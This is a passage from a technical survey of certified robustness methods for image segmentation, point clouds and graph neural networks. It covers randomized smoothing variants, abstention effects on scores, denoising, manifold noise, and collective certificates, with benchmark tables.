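In 2021, Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes such as road, car and rider. They also tested it on ShapeNet, a set of 3D objects in which the model labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as the wing of an aeroplane. The table compares three models on 100 inputs from each set, with the street scenes at half scale: an ordinary network, a base model trained on noisy inputs but used without voting, and the certified model.

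| Model | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes abstention | ShapeNet accuracy | ShapeNet abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96% | 0.76 | none | 91% | none |
| Noise-trained base model | 89% | 0.51 | none | 86% | none |
| Certified model | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 71% | 25% |

The certified radius is 0.34 for the street scenes and 0.26 for the point clouds. On Cityscapes, most of the loss comes from training on noise, which lowers accuracy by seven points and mIoU by a third. Certification lowers accuracy by another three points. Since mIoU gives a small class such as riders the same weight as the road, its sharp fall suggests that the noise mainly hurts rare classes and small objects.

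A radius of 0.34 is small for an image of this size. A perturbation that large, spread evenly over all the values in a half-scale street scene, changes each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 255-step brightness scale.

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) later ran SegCertify on a wider range of images, using a network trained at σ = 0.25. Pascal Context and COCO-Stuff-10K are both sets of varied photographs. Fischer and colleagues also used Pascal Context, and COCO-Stuff-10K has 171 classes. Each cell gives the share of pixels that are both correct and certified, with the abstention rate in brackets.

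| Noise σ | Threshold τ | Copies | Radius | Cityscapes | Pascal Context | COCO-Stuff-10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 89% (7%) | 57% (20%) | 58% (20%) |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 86% (12%) | 53% (30%) | 53% (31%) |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 41% (26%) | 15% (41%) | 31% (45%) |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 36% (39%) | 12% (59%) | 26% (61%) |

On Pascal Context, the base model without certification labels 58% of pixels correctly. At the smallest radius, SegCertify abstains on a fifth of the pixels but loses only one point of accuracy, so the base model probably mislabeled most of those pixels. On COCO-Stuff-10K, the base model labels 65% of pixels correctly, and certification lowers accuracy by seven points.

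Raising the threshold is a much better way to get a larger radius than adding noise. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, the Cityscapes model certifies 86% of pixels to a radius of 0.41. At σ = 0.50 and τ = 0.75, it certifies only 41% to a radius of 0.34. The higher threshold requires five times as many noisy copies of each image. Fischer and colleagues reported in 2021 that 86% of pixels were certified at σ = 0.50 and τ = 0.75, more than twice the 41% here. They used half-scale images, and the two experiments may differ in other ways, so the 2021 figure shouldn't be taken as typical of that noise level.

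Training on noisy images matters as much for segmentation as it does for single labels. Niazi and colleagues ran SegCertify on a face segmentation network that had not been trained on noisy images. It certified 90% of pixels as correct at σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.07. At σ = 0.5, the share fell to 27%.

### Where the method abstains

Noise can shift the edge that a segmentation network draws between a car and the road by a pixel or two. Pixels near the edge then alternate between the two labels and fail the test, while pixels well inside the car keep their label. Anani and colleagues measured this on 100 images from each dataset. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of border pixels and 5.1% of the others. The overall abstention rate was 7.3%, which implies that borders make up about 15% of the pixels and two fifths of the abstentions.

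Abstentions are less concentrated at object borders on harder images. On COCO-Stuff-10K, the method abstained on 26.4% of border pixels but also on 20.5% of the rest. Many of these abstentions cover whole regions where the network's predictions vary between related classes, such as dirt, grass, gravel and sand. Later methods recover some of these pixels by certifying a broader label such as "ground" or, as in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), by removing noise from the copies before segmenting them.

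Certification lowers accuracy by 15 points on ShapeNet point clouds, compared with three on Cityscapes street scenes, probably because noise affects the two kinds of input differently. In a photograph, noise changes a pixel's brightness but not its position. In a point cloud, the positions are the data, so noise blurs the shape and thin parts run into their neighbours. If the object fits in a sphere of radius 1, noise with σ = 0.25 moves each point by 0.4 on average. Results for rotations, which turn the object but preserve its shape, fit this explanation. In that test, the base model scored 77% and the certified model 69%, with abstentions on 16% of points. A shortage of noisy copies doesn't explain the 15-point drop, because Fischer and colleagues used 1,000 of them.

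### How abstention distorts the scores

Leaving abstentions out of the accuracy makes the method look far better. The certified ShapeNet model labels 71% of all points correctly and abstains on 25%, so its accuracy on the points it labels is about 95%, higher than the ordinary network's 91%. On Cityscapes, the same calculation raises accuracy from 86% to 96%. Massena and colleagues argue that abstentions should count as errors, because a system that depends on the mask still has to act when labels are missing. *Robust Privacy* (2026) also counts abstentions when it certifies single labels, since omitting them would overstate the guarantee. In its attack experiments, however, it forces the model to answer so that an attack can't fail just because the model abstained.

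IoU can improve when a model abstains. In the earlier example of a car with an IoU of 0.73, 100 of the 900 pixels the model marked as car were wrong. If the model abstains on those 100, the combined area shrinks from 1,100 pixels to 1,000 and the IoU rises to 0.80, even though the model finds no more of the car. This may partly explain why the certified Cityscapes model has a higher mIoU than its base model despite lower accuracy. Voting over many copies may also remove some errors.

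A low abstention rate can be just as misleading. On street scenes in adverse conditions, Anani and colleagues found that raising the noise from σ = 0.33 to 0.50 cut SegCertify's certified accuracy from 57% to 25%, while abstentions went from 27% to 26%. Under heavy noise, a network can give a pixel the same wrong label in nearly every noisy copy, and the pixel then passes the test easily. Niazi and colleagues' face model shows a similar pattern. Its certified accuracy stays at 27% when σ doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, as one would expect if the network labelled almost everything as one class regardless of the image.

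An attack can also push mIoU below the value computed for the certified mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) explains that a worst-case bound on mIoU is useless in practice because it has to allow for false positives among the uncertified pixels. Suppose a pedestrian covers 10,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image, and the method certifies 9,000 of them correctly but abstains on 100,000 pixels in total. An attacker might turn all 99,000 abstained pixels outside the pedestrian into "pedestrian". The guaranteed IoU for that class is then only 9,000/109,000, or about 0.08, even though 90% of the pedestrian is certified. The share of pixels that are both certified and correct avoids this problem because it stays valid whatever happens to the rest of the mask.

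## Certifying more pixels with coarser labels, denoising and structured noise

SegCertify abstains on a pixel when no label wins enough of the votes across noisy copies of the image. Researchers have tried to recover such pixels by merging the competing labels, removing noise from the copies before segmenting them, and using noise that damages the image less. All of these methods keep SegCertify's voting and statistical test.

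### Coarser labels for unstable pixels

When a pixel alternates between related labels such as rider and person, Anani and colleagues' algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, certifies it as "human" instead of abstaining. The algorithm needs a class hierarchy, a tree of labels drawn up in advance. For street scenes, the 19 Cityscapes classes form the finest level. A bus is a "vehicle" one level up and a "dynamic obstacle" two levels up. A few classes, such as road, have no parent, so the method treats them exactly as SegCertify does.

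1. Run the network on n₀ noisy copies and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Compute the gap between the two most probable classes. A pixel with a large gap stays at the finest level, and a smaller gap sends it to a coarser one.
3. Run the network on n fresh noisy copies, replace each predicted label with its ancestor at the pixel's level, and count the votes.
4. Test the counts as SegCertify does, with the same correction for the number of pixels and the same radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

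Suppose the model labels a pixel car in 60 of 100 fresh copies, truck in 39 and road in one. On a full-size street scene with τ = 0.75, a label needs about 98 votes, so SegCertify abstains. If step 2 assigned the pixel to the level of "vehicle", the car and truck votes are combined, and that label passes with 99.

AdaptiveCertify fixes the level and the candidate label before it draws the votes it tests, and it draws those votes from fresh copies to keep the test valid. If it tried "vehicle" on the same votes after "car" failed, each pixel would get several chances to pass by luck, and the error rate could exceed α. Once the level is fixed, merging labels defines a new base model with fewer labels, and the smoothing theorem holds for any base model.

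The proof keeps each pixel's level fixed, but the algorithm might choose a different level on an attacked image. This does little harm because a certified label keeps more than half of the votes under any attack within the radius, and a label that correctly passes the test on the attacked image also has more than half. The two labels must therefore share some votes, which in a tree is possible only if one contains the other. An attack could turn "car" into "vehicle" or cause an abstention, but not turn "car" into "person".

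Certified accuracy is a poor score for this method, because labelling every pixel "everything" would earn 100%. Anani and colleagues use certified information gain instead. A pixel with a correct certified label scores

1 − log G / log C,

where C is the number of original classes and G is the number that the label covers. Wrong and abstained pixels score zero, and the result for an image is the average over all pixels. With 19 classes, an exact label scores 1, "human" scores 0.76 because it covers two classes, and a label covering six classes scores 0.39. For SegCertify, the score equals certified accuracy. One weakness is that it depends on how many classes the dataset has: the same six-class label would score 0.65 on COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171. It also ignores which distinctions matter to the user. A self-driving car can brake for a "human" without knowing whether it is a rider.

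The table gives results for 100 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Abstention, SegCertify | Abstention, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes in adverse conditions | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

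Abstentions fall by a fifth to a third, but information gain barely rises, even though Anani and colleagues tuned the gap thresholds for each dataset to maximise it. On COCO-Stuff-10K, the method certifies 7.5% more of the pixels. If all of these had correct six-class labels, information gain would have risen by about 0.05, but it rose by only 0.02. Some of the new labels must be coarser than that or wrong, and some pixels probably received a coarse label when a fine one could have been certified. Coarse labels also help little when noise overwhelms the network. At σ = 0.5, abstentions on Cityscapes drop from 26% to 15%, but information gain only rises from 0.41 to 0.44.

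### Removing the noise before segmentation

Randomized smoothing requires Gaussian noise on the input image but allows any processing of the noisy copy afterwards. A denoiser followed by a segmentation network is a single function from a noisy image to a mask, so the theorem applies with that function as the base model. If the denoiser adds a false detail, the method may lose accuracy or abstain more often, but the certificate stays valid. However, processing the image before adding noise could magnify an attack, and the radius would then apply to the processed image rather than the one the attacker changed.

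DenoiseCertify, the method in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Developers train such a model by adding noise to images in many small steps and teaching it to undo them. At step t, a training image x has become √βₜ x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − βₜ, where βₜ shrinks as t grows. A smoothing copy is x plus noise of variance σ². Multiplying it by √βₜ gives it the form the diffusion model expects, provided that

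(1 − βₜ) / βₜ = σ².

For σ = 0.5, this gives βₜ = 0.8, so the program multiplies the copy by 0.89 and the model predicts the clean image from that step in a single call. This works better than undoing the steps one at a time, which at σ = 1 takes 258 calls per copy and correctly certifies 29% of Cityscapes pixels, compared with 47% for a single call. Repeated calls tend to generate a new picture. In one photograph, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared.

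The next table compares certified pixel accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, with 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75. SegCertify uses a network trained on noise of σ = 0.25. DenoiseCertify uses a newer and more accurate type of network, a vision transformer, trained only on clean images.

| Noise σ | Radius | Cityscapes, SegCertify | Cityscapes, DenoiseCertify | Pascal Context, SegCertify | Pascal Context, DenoiseCertify |
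|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 77% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 65% | 17% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 6% | 47% | 8% | 28% |

The paper reports a mean improvement of 21 points. That average combines an 11-point loss on Cityscapes at the lowest noise level with large gains at noise levels the SegCertify network was not trained on. The change of network also contributes to the improvement. When both methods use the noise-trained network on Cityscapes, denoising lowers accuracy from 88% to 70% at σ = 0.25 and raises it from 34% to 55% at σ = 0.5.

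SegCertify does much better at these radii when it uses a higher threshold instead of more noise. On Cityscapes with τ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues report 86% at a radius of 0.41 and 76% at 0.52. Both results beat DenoiseCertify's 65% at 0.34, though they come from a different set of images. On Pascal Context, the two methods perform about equally well.

The stronger reason to use denoising is that it works with networks that were not trained on noise. An ordinary network certifies 18% of full-size Cityscapes pixels correctly at σ = 0.25, and denoising raises this to 58%. Much of the remaining loss comes from resolution. The denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a full street scene has 32 times as many pixels, so the program has to shrink each noisy copy, denoise it and enlarge it again, which blurs small objects. Segmenting at a quarter of the original width and height,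 close to the denoiser's resolution, raises the ordinary network's certified accuracy to 78%. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and increases the time per full-size image from 93 to 131 seconds.

### Denoising medical images

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the same method to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They did not retrain the denoiser, which had learned from everyday photographs. They report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. For chest X-rays, the scores with denoising were:

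| Noise σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

SegCertify, with a network trained on noise, did slightly better at σ = 0.25, scoring 0.83 on the clavicles. At σ = 1 its scores fell to 0.07 or less for all three. On skin lesions, denoising scored higher at every noise level, with 0.85 against 0.79 at σ = 0.25 and 0.77 against zero at σ = 1. Large organs can still be segmented under heavy noise because their shape remains visible after denoising. The clavicles are thin, so a denoiser that removes fine detail can remove their edges.

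These scores leave out the pixels on which the method abstains, so they are not lower bounds on the whole mask's score under attack. At σ = 1, the method abstains on 12% of the X-ray, which could include a large part of a thin bone. Leaving out abstentions may also explain why the noise-trained network has a certified score of 0.96 for the lungs but only 0.91 on clean images without voting.

### Noise along the directions in which images vary

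SegCertify adds the same amount of noise to every pixel value, which looks like television static. Randomized Manifold Smoothing, by Niazi and colleagues, adds noise only in directions in which similar images differ from one another. For faces, the noisy copies have different smiles, eye shapes or hair. (Noise can also vary between regions of an image, an approach that some collective certificates use.)

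1. Find the 500 training images closest to the input in Euclidean distance.
2. Compute the directions u₁, u₂, … in which these neighbours vary most, and the variance λⱼ along each.
3. Make each noisy copy by adding Σⱼ σ√λⱼ zⱼ uⱼ to the input, where the zⱼ are independent standard normal numbers.
4. Count the votes and test them as SegCertify does.

Dividing the movement along each direction by √λⱼ turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so Cohen and colleagues' bound applies in the rescaled coordinates. The certificate covers every change of the form

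δ = Σⱼ √λⱼ vⱼ uⱼ with ‖v‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

These changes fill an ellipsoid around the image, whereas a pixel-norm certificate covers a ball. Five hundred neighbours vary in at most 499 directions, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A change to one pixel, or a little static, will almost always point outside those directions, and the certificate then does not cover it, however small it is. An attacker who can edit pixels freely can therefore leave the ellipsoid. Within the covered directions, the radius is measured in standard deviations of the neighbouring images. A radius of 0.34 permits a movement of 3.4 in a direction where the neighbours have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.034 where they have one of 0.1. A ball of radius 0.34 permits a Euclidean movement of 0.34 in every direction, so equal radii for the two certificates do not mean equal robustness.

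The noise also depends on the image. The proof applies the directions found for the original image to the altered one. A program that received only the altered image would search for neighbours again and might get different directions. The certificate does not guarantee that smoothing with the two sets of directions gives the same result. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noise that changes with the input can invalidate a certificate unless it changes slowly.

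They tested the method on 100 faces from CelebAMask-HQ, in which each pixel belongs to one of 19 classes such as skin, hair or upper lip. They compared it at the same σ with SegCertify, which adds equal noise to every pixel.

| Noise σ | Certified accuracy, equal noise | Certified accuracy, manifold noise | Certified mIoU, equal noise | Certified mIoU, manifold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.46% | 93.99% | 60.76% | 73.37% |
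| 0.50 | 26.87% | 84.27% | 5.39% | 57.44% |
| 1.00 | 26.99% | 67.77% | 2.12% | 35.58% |

At σ = 0.5, abstentions also fall from 40% to 14%. However, on a related task, deciding whether a face is smiling, Niazi and colleagues found that noise spread equally in all directions was about six times larger in Euclidean length than manifold noise with the same σ. Shrinking it to match raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 45% to 80%, compared with 91% for manifold noise, so most of the gap came from the size of the noise. At σ = 1, shrinking the noise barely helped, giving 47% against 86% for manifold noise. Restricting noise of the same size to the neighbours' directions gave 82%, which suggests that the choice of directions matters most when there is a lot of noise. The segmentation network also had no training on noisy images, which puts noise spread in all directions at a further disadvantage.

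Stability is also not always desirable here. If a natural variation opens the mouth, some pixels should change from lip to teeth, and a certificate that their labels stay the same would certify a mistake. The method suits aligned portraits, in which the same pixel usually shows the same part of the face. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that pixel distance is less meaningful for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere. Certifying one smile image with 500 neighbours took between 21 and 236 seconds. The noisy copies took at most eight seconds of that, and the search for neighbours took most of the time in the slower runs.

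### Certifying explanation maps

SegCertify's test works for any output that gives each pixel one of a few labels. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply it to attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. A small attack can change such a map completely without changing the decision. They label the highest-scoring K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", repeat this on 100 noisy copies of the image, and certify the labels that win. In most of their tests, the radius is 0.10.

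They compared 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, the most certified pixels came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Several gradient-based methods had almost none. A stable map can still be useless, though. Two gradient-based methods, applied to the final layer of one network, produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Most of the pattern's pixels were certified, but it located the object behind the decision no better than chance.

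### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

All these methods need many forward passes per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, avoid most of them by using a proxy certificate, a quick check that approves a label if the network is confident enough on one noisy copy of the image. To set the confidence threshold, they run full randomized smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images and measure how often the quick check approves an image that smoothing rejects. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps this rate below a limit, which they tighten to allow for attacks. For a 5% error rate at σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.4% at radius 0.5.

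On ImageNet, the proxy reduced the forward passes from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are used to choose the label. It certified 49% of images correctly at radius 0.14, compared with 56% for full smoothing, and 28% at radius 0.5, compared with 48%.

The method does not yet apply to masks. Zargarbashi and colleagues define it for models that return one label and tested it on image and text classification. If a whole mask were treated as one label, a single unstable pixel could again prevent its certification. Controlling the average share of falsely approved pixels looks possible, but the proof would need to be extended because it treats each approval as either right or wrong. The method would also save less computation on masks, because SegCertify often uses only about 110 passes.

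The larger drawback would be that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the average error over many images but not the error on any single image. SegCertify's 0.1% limit on false certificates applies to each image separately. A marginal limit of 5% on pixels would allow an average of about 105,000 false certificates per full-size street scene. These errors could be concentrated in night scenes or on pedestrians. The limit would also no longer hold if the camera moved to a city unlike the one in the calibration images.

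## Counting how many predictions one attack can change

SegCertify and the methods built on it certify each pixel separately, so adding up the certified pixels often understates how many labels stay the same under a single attack. Collective certificates can give a higher count because they account for the limit on the total perturbation, which means that a larger change to one part of the image leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

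### Why separate certificates give a low count

As before, let sᵢ(x′) = 1 if pixel i keeps its label on the altered input x′, and 0 if it does not. Since nobody can compute this for every x′, let cᵢ(x′) = 1 only if a certificate proves it. Then

min Σᵢ sᵢ(x′) ≥ min Σᵢ cᵢ(x′) ≥ Σᵢ min cᵢ(x′),

where every minimum runs over the inputs that the threat model allows. The first inequality holds because a certified label does stay the same. The second holds because, whichever x′ minimises the middle expression, each of its terms is at least as large as that pixel's own minimum. Counting separately certified pixels gives the expression on the right, and a collective certificate computes the one in the middle.

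The two expressions can be equal. Suppose three pixels have certified radii of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in the same norm, and the attacker has a budget of 0.6. A single change of size 0.6, in any direction, exceeds the first two radii but not the third, so both expressions equal 1. The same happens whenever every certificate is a plain ball around the image, as in SegCertify. A collective certificate can improve the count only if the individual certificates also describe where in the image a change affects each prediction.

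Now suppose that one label depends only on the left half of an image and another only on the right half, and that each has a certified radius of 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 might change either label. Changing both takes at least 0.8 in each half, and squared ℓ2 sizes add up across separate regions, so the whole change would have size

√(0.8² + 0.8²) = √1.28 ≈ 1.13.

At a budget of 1.0, at least one label must stay unchanged, although separate certificates guarantee neither label. The gain grows with the number of regions. With 100 such regions and a budget of 2, the attacker can change at most 6 labels (2²/0.8² = 6.25), so at least 94 stay unchanged, while separate certificates still guarantee none.

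This argument depends on the norm. If the threat model limits the number of changes, the changes needed to break separate labels add up, so two labels that each require seven changes require 14 together. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change both halves at full strength at once. The individual radii can come from any method, including the Lipschitz bounds in a later section.

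### Graphs with small neighbourhoods

Schuchardt and colleagues presented the first collective certificate in 2021, for graph neural networks. These models label the nodes of a graph using each node's attributes and connections. In Citeseer, a common test set, the 2,110 nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the attributes record which words a paper contains. A two-layer network labels a paper using only papers at most two citations away. This neighbourhood is the prediction's receptive field, and changes outside it don't affect the label.

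The certificate starts from an existing single-node certificate, which gives each prediction n a number pₙ, the smallest number of changes it cannot rule out. It then looks for the attack that breaks the most of these certificates. Let bₘ be the number of attributes changed at node m, let ψₙₘ = 1 if node m is in the receptive field of prediction n and 0 otherwise, and let tₙ = 1 if prediction n survives. For a total budget of r changes, the problem is to

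minimise Σₙ tₙ, subject to Σₘ ψₙₘ bₘ ≥ pₙ(1 − tₙ) for every n, and Σₘ bₘ ≤ r.

The first condition allows tₙ to be zero only if at least pₙ changes fall inside prediction n's receptive field. The minimum is the number of predictions guaranteed to stay unchanged.

For example, a graph might have 100 separate groups of 15 nodes, where every prediction depends on its whole group and can withstand six changes. If an attacker can make 20 changes, separate certificates guarantee none of the 1,500 predictions. But the attacker needs seven changes to break a group, so 20 changes can break at most two groups, and the other 1,470 predictions survive.

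This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can take very long to solve. On the citation graph Cora-ML, it took up to 94 hours for attacks of at most a dozen changes. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The result is still a valid lower bound because allowing fractions only adds to the attacker's options. In the example, the six leftover changes now count as breaking six sevenths of a third group, so the guarantee falls from 1,470 to 1,457. In the cases small enough to solve exactly, the relaxation reduced the number of certified predictions by at most 4.3%. Solving the relaxed problem took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer and about five and a half minutes on PubMed, a graph of nearly 20,000 nodes.

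The table gives the average budget that each approach can certify. Reuters and WebKB are graphs built from text collections.

| Graph and attack | Separate certificates | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deleting attributes | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters, deleting attributes | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB, deleting attributes | 8.08 | 309.32 |
| Citeseer, adding attributes (at most 21 per node) | 17.12 | 971.36 |

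These averages weight each budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so a long tail of large budgets raises them even though few nodes remain certified there. They do not mean that a typical paper on Citeseer keeps its label when an attacker deletes 351 of its words. In a harder test on Cora-ML, the attacker could delete both attributes and edges. Separate certificates could guarantee half of the predictions against at most six attribute deletions, while the collective certificate could guarantee half against 39.

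The program can also include limits that the single-node certificates omit, such as a cap on changes per node or on the number of nodes an attacker controls. On Cora-ML, at a total budget of 1,000, the certified share more than doubled when the attacker could delete only one edge per node. If the attacker controls a fixed number of nodes, the certified share eventually stops falling as the total budget grows.

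Separate and collective certificates can rank the same models differently. Separate certificates were strongest on Cora-ML, while collective certificates were strongest on PubMed, which Schuchardt and colleagues attribute to the structure of the graphs. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) found a similar reversal between Cora and Citeseer, and also found that better single-node certificates usually led to better collective ones.

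### Attackers who add nodes

The first collective certificate is no better than a separate count if the attacker can add edges. In a two-layer network, a new edge can bring any node into any other node's receptive field, so the certificate has to treat every prediction as depending on the whole graph. It therefore has no advantage against an important attack, in which someone creates fake accounts or papers and links them to real ones.

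*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by randomly deleting nodes and edges. The attacker can add a limited number of nodes after training, with any attributes but only a few edges each. An added node can influence a prediction only if every node and edge on some path from it to the node being classified survives the deletion. If the probability of this is less than half the winning label's lead over the runner-up, the prediction is safe.

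Suppose the method deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8. A fake node linked directly to a target node then influences the target's prediction in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the random copies. Even a prediction that is the same in every copy loses its certificate once 35 fake nodes link to its node, because 1 − 0.98³⁵ is just over one half. If each prediction is certified separately, every certificate therefore fails when the attacker has 35 or more fake nodes. But 140 fake nodes with four edges each have 560 edges in total, so they can link 35 times to at most 16 targets.

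Longer paths make the real problem harder, because fake nodes can also link to each other. The exact program then contains products of unknowns and is NP-hard, so Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program that takes about a minute to solve. They tested it on 100 correctly labelled Citeseer nodes at a time, using the deletion rates above.

| Fake nodes added | 20 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
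| Certified separately | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified collectively | 97% | 93% | 86% | 81% |

The collective figure is lower at 20 fake nodes because of the relaxation. Both certificates use the same random copies, so a user can compute both and report the larger count.

These deletion rates also remove most of the real graph. A Citeseer node has about 3.5 neighbours, so by the same arithmetic, information from any of them reaches it in only about 7% of copies. The model has to label most papers from their own words. Lai and colleagues excluded settings that performed worse than a network that ignores the graph, but much of the robustness still comes from the model making little use of the connections.

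A strong certificate for each separate prediction can also hold against large attacks. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs and guarantees node labels against up to 200 arbitrary changes to edges and nodes, with no sampling error. For corrupted training data, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) and Ghitu and Wicker all give collective certificates based on the same shared-budget idea.

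### More noise far from the pixel

Most segmentation networks have large receptive fields, but each pixel's label usually depends more on nearby pixels than on distant ones. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues call such models softly local in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022). Their method adds little noise near a pixel, to keep its label accurate, and more noise further away, to limit how much an attacker can influence the label from there.

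1. Divide the image into a grid, for example three rows of five cells.
2. For one cell, make noisy copies of the whole image, with noise of standard deviation σ_min in that cell and progressively more in cells further away.
3. Segment the copies, keep only the labels inside the chosen cell, and take a vote for each pixel.
4. Repeat this for every cell and put the results together into one mask.

With σ_min = 0.15 and an upper setting of 1.0, the noise level on a grid five cells wide rises from 0.15 in the pixel's own cell to 0.32 in the next cell and 0.83 four cells away. This level depends only on position, so an attacker cannot alter it by changing the image.

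Let σₖ be the noise in cell k, bₖ the squared ℓ2 size of the attacker's change in that cell, and q the winning label's share of votes. The label is safe if

Σₖ bₖ/σₖ² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

As with manifold noise, the certificate applies Cohen and colleagues' bound in rescaled coordinates and covers an ellipsoid. Here the ellipsoid is wider in directions with more noise. Two pixels in different cells have ellipsoids that are narrow in different directions, so an attacker who wants to change both predictions has to divide the perturbation budget.

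The collective certificate solves the same program as the graph certificate. The weights 1/σₖ² replace the zeros and ones of the receptive field, the right-hand side of the inequality above replaces pₙ, and the total budget is ε². With unlimited noise outside a pixel's receptive field, the weights there become zero and the method reproduces the graph certificate. Because all pixels in a cell share the same weights, rounding their thresholds down to a fixed number of values can keep the program from growing with image resolution.

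Suppose an image has two halves of 1,000 pixels each. The noise is 0.2 in a pixel's own half and 1.0 in the other, and every label wins 97.7% of the votes, so Φ⁻¹(q) = 2. The left half's certificates break when 25b₁ + b₂ reaches 4, which takes a change of size 0.40 if the attack is confined to that half. The smallest attack that breaks the certificates in both halves sets b₁ = b₂ = 4/26 and has a total size of 0.55. For budgets between these sizes, separate certificates guarantee none of the 2,000 labels, while the exact program guarantees 1,000. At a budget of 0.5, the relaxed version guarantees only 375, because it allows the attacker to partly break every certificate. All the experiments below use the relaxed version, which loses less than it otherwise would because the method first sets aside any pixel that the full budget could not break even in its most sensitive cell.

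For pixels in the same cell, a collective certificate is no stronger than separate ones. Their ellipsoids have the same shape and differ only in size, so a change that falls outside the larger one also falls outside the smaller, as with plain balls. If a pedestrian fits inside one cell, for example, both approaches guarantee the same number of the pedestrian's pixels. The collective certificate is stronger for large objects and for counts over the whole image.

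### Tests on photographs and street scenes

Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing with two other methods on 100 half-scale photographs from Pascal VOC. One was SegCertify, modified to give each pixel its own radius and count the pixels that are robust at a given budget. The other was Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing, which here bounds the number of changed labels. That bound does not identify the changed pixels, so computing certified accuracy requires assuming that the attacker changes correct labels first.

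They trained models at many noise levels and plotted each model's mIoU against its average certified radius. A method is counted as better at a given accuracy if no setting of the other method has both a higher mIoU and a larger average certified radius. The table summarises the comparison with SegCertify. U-Net and DeepLabv3 are common types of segmentation network.

| Model and grid | Copies per image, localized | Copies per image, SegCertify | Where localized smoothing wins |
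|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net limited to quarters of the image, 2 × 2 | 153,600 | 153,600 | Larger radii at the same mIoU |
| Ordinary U-Net, 3 × 5 | 153,600 | 10,240 | mIoU above 35.3% |
| Ordinary U-Net, 3 × 5 | 153,600 | 153,600 | mIoU of 52.4–57.8% or above 60.8% |
| DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, 4 × 6 | 3,686,400 | 153,600 | mIoU below 21% |
| DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, 4 × 6 | 153,600 | 153,600 | mIoU below 11% |

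The first row is the most favourable case. The model segments each quarter of the photograph with the other three set to zero, so the quarters are independent and the attacker must divide the budget between them. Schuchardt and colleagues report an average radius up to 22.4 percentage points larger than SegCertify's, presumably meaning a difference of 0.224. Both methods beat center smoothing.

Localized smoothing still helps with the ordinary U-Net, which can use the whole image, if each pixel gets the same number of votes as under SegCertify. One SegCertify model has an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. A localized model has an mIoU about six points higher and a slightly larger radius, 0.25.

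This result depends on the linear program. With noise rising from 0.15, the separate certificates hold only up to a budget of 0.45, less than those of a SegCertify model with σ = 0.2. Solving the program raises the limit to 1.15. The separate certificates stop at 0.45 because of sampling. After correcting for the photograph's 41,500 pixels, even 10,240 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 2.97σ, which is 0.45 when σ = 0.15. The 1.15 limit is the largest budget at which the program can still guarantee some correct labels, not a radius within which the whole mask is safe.

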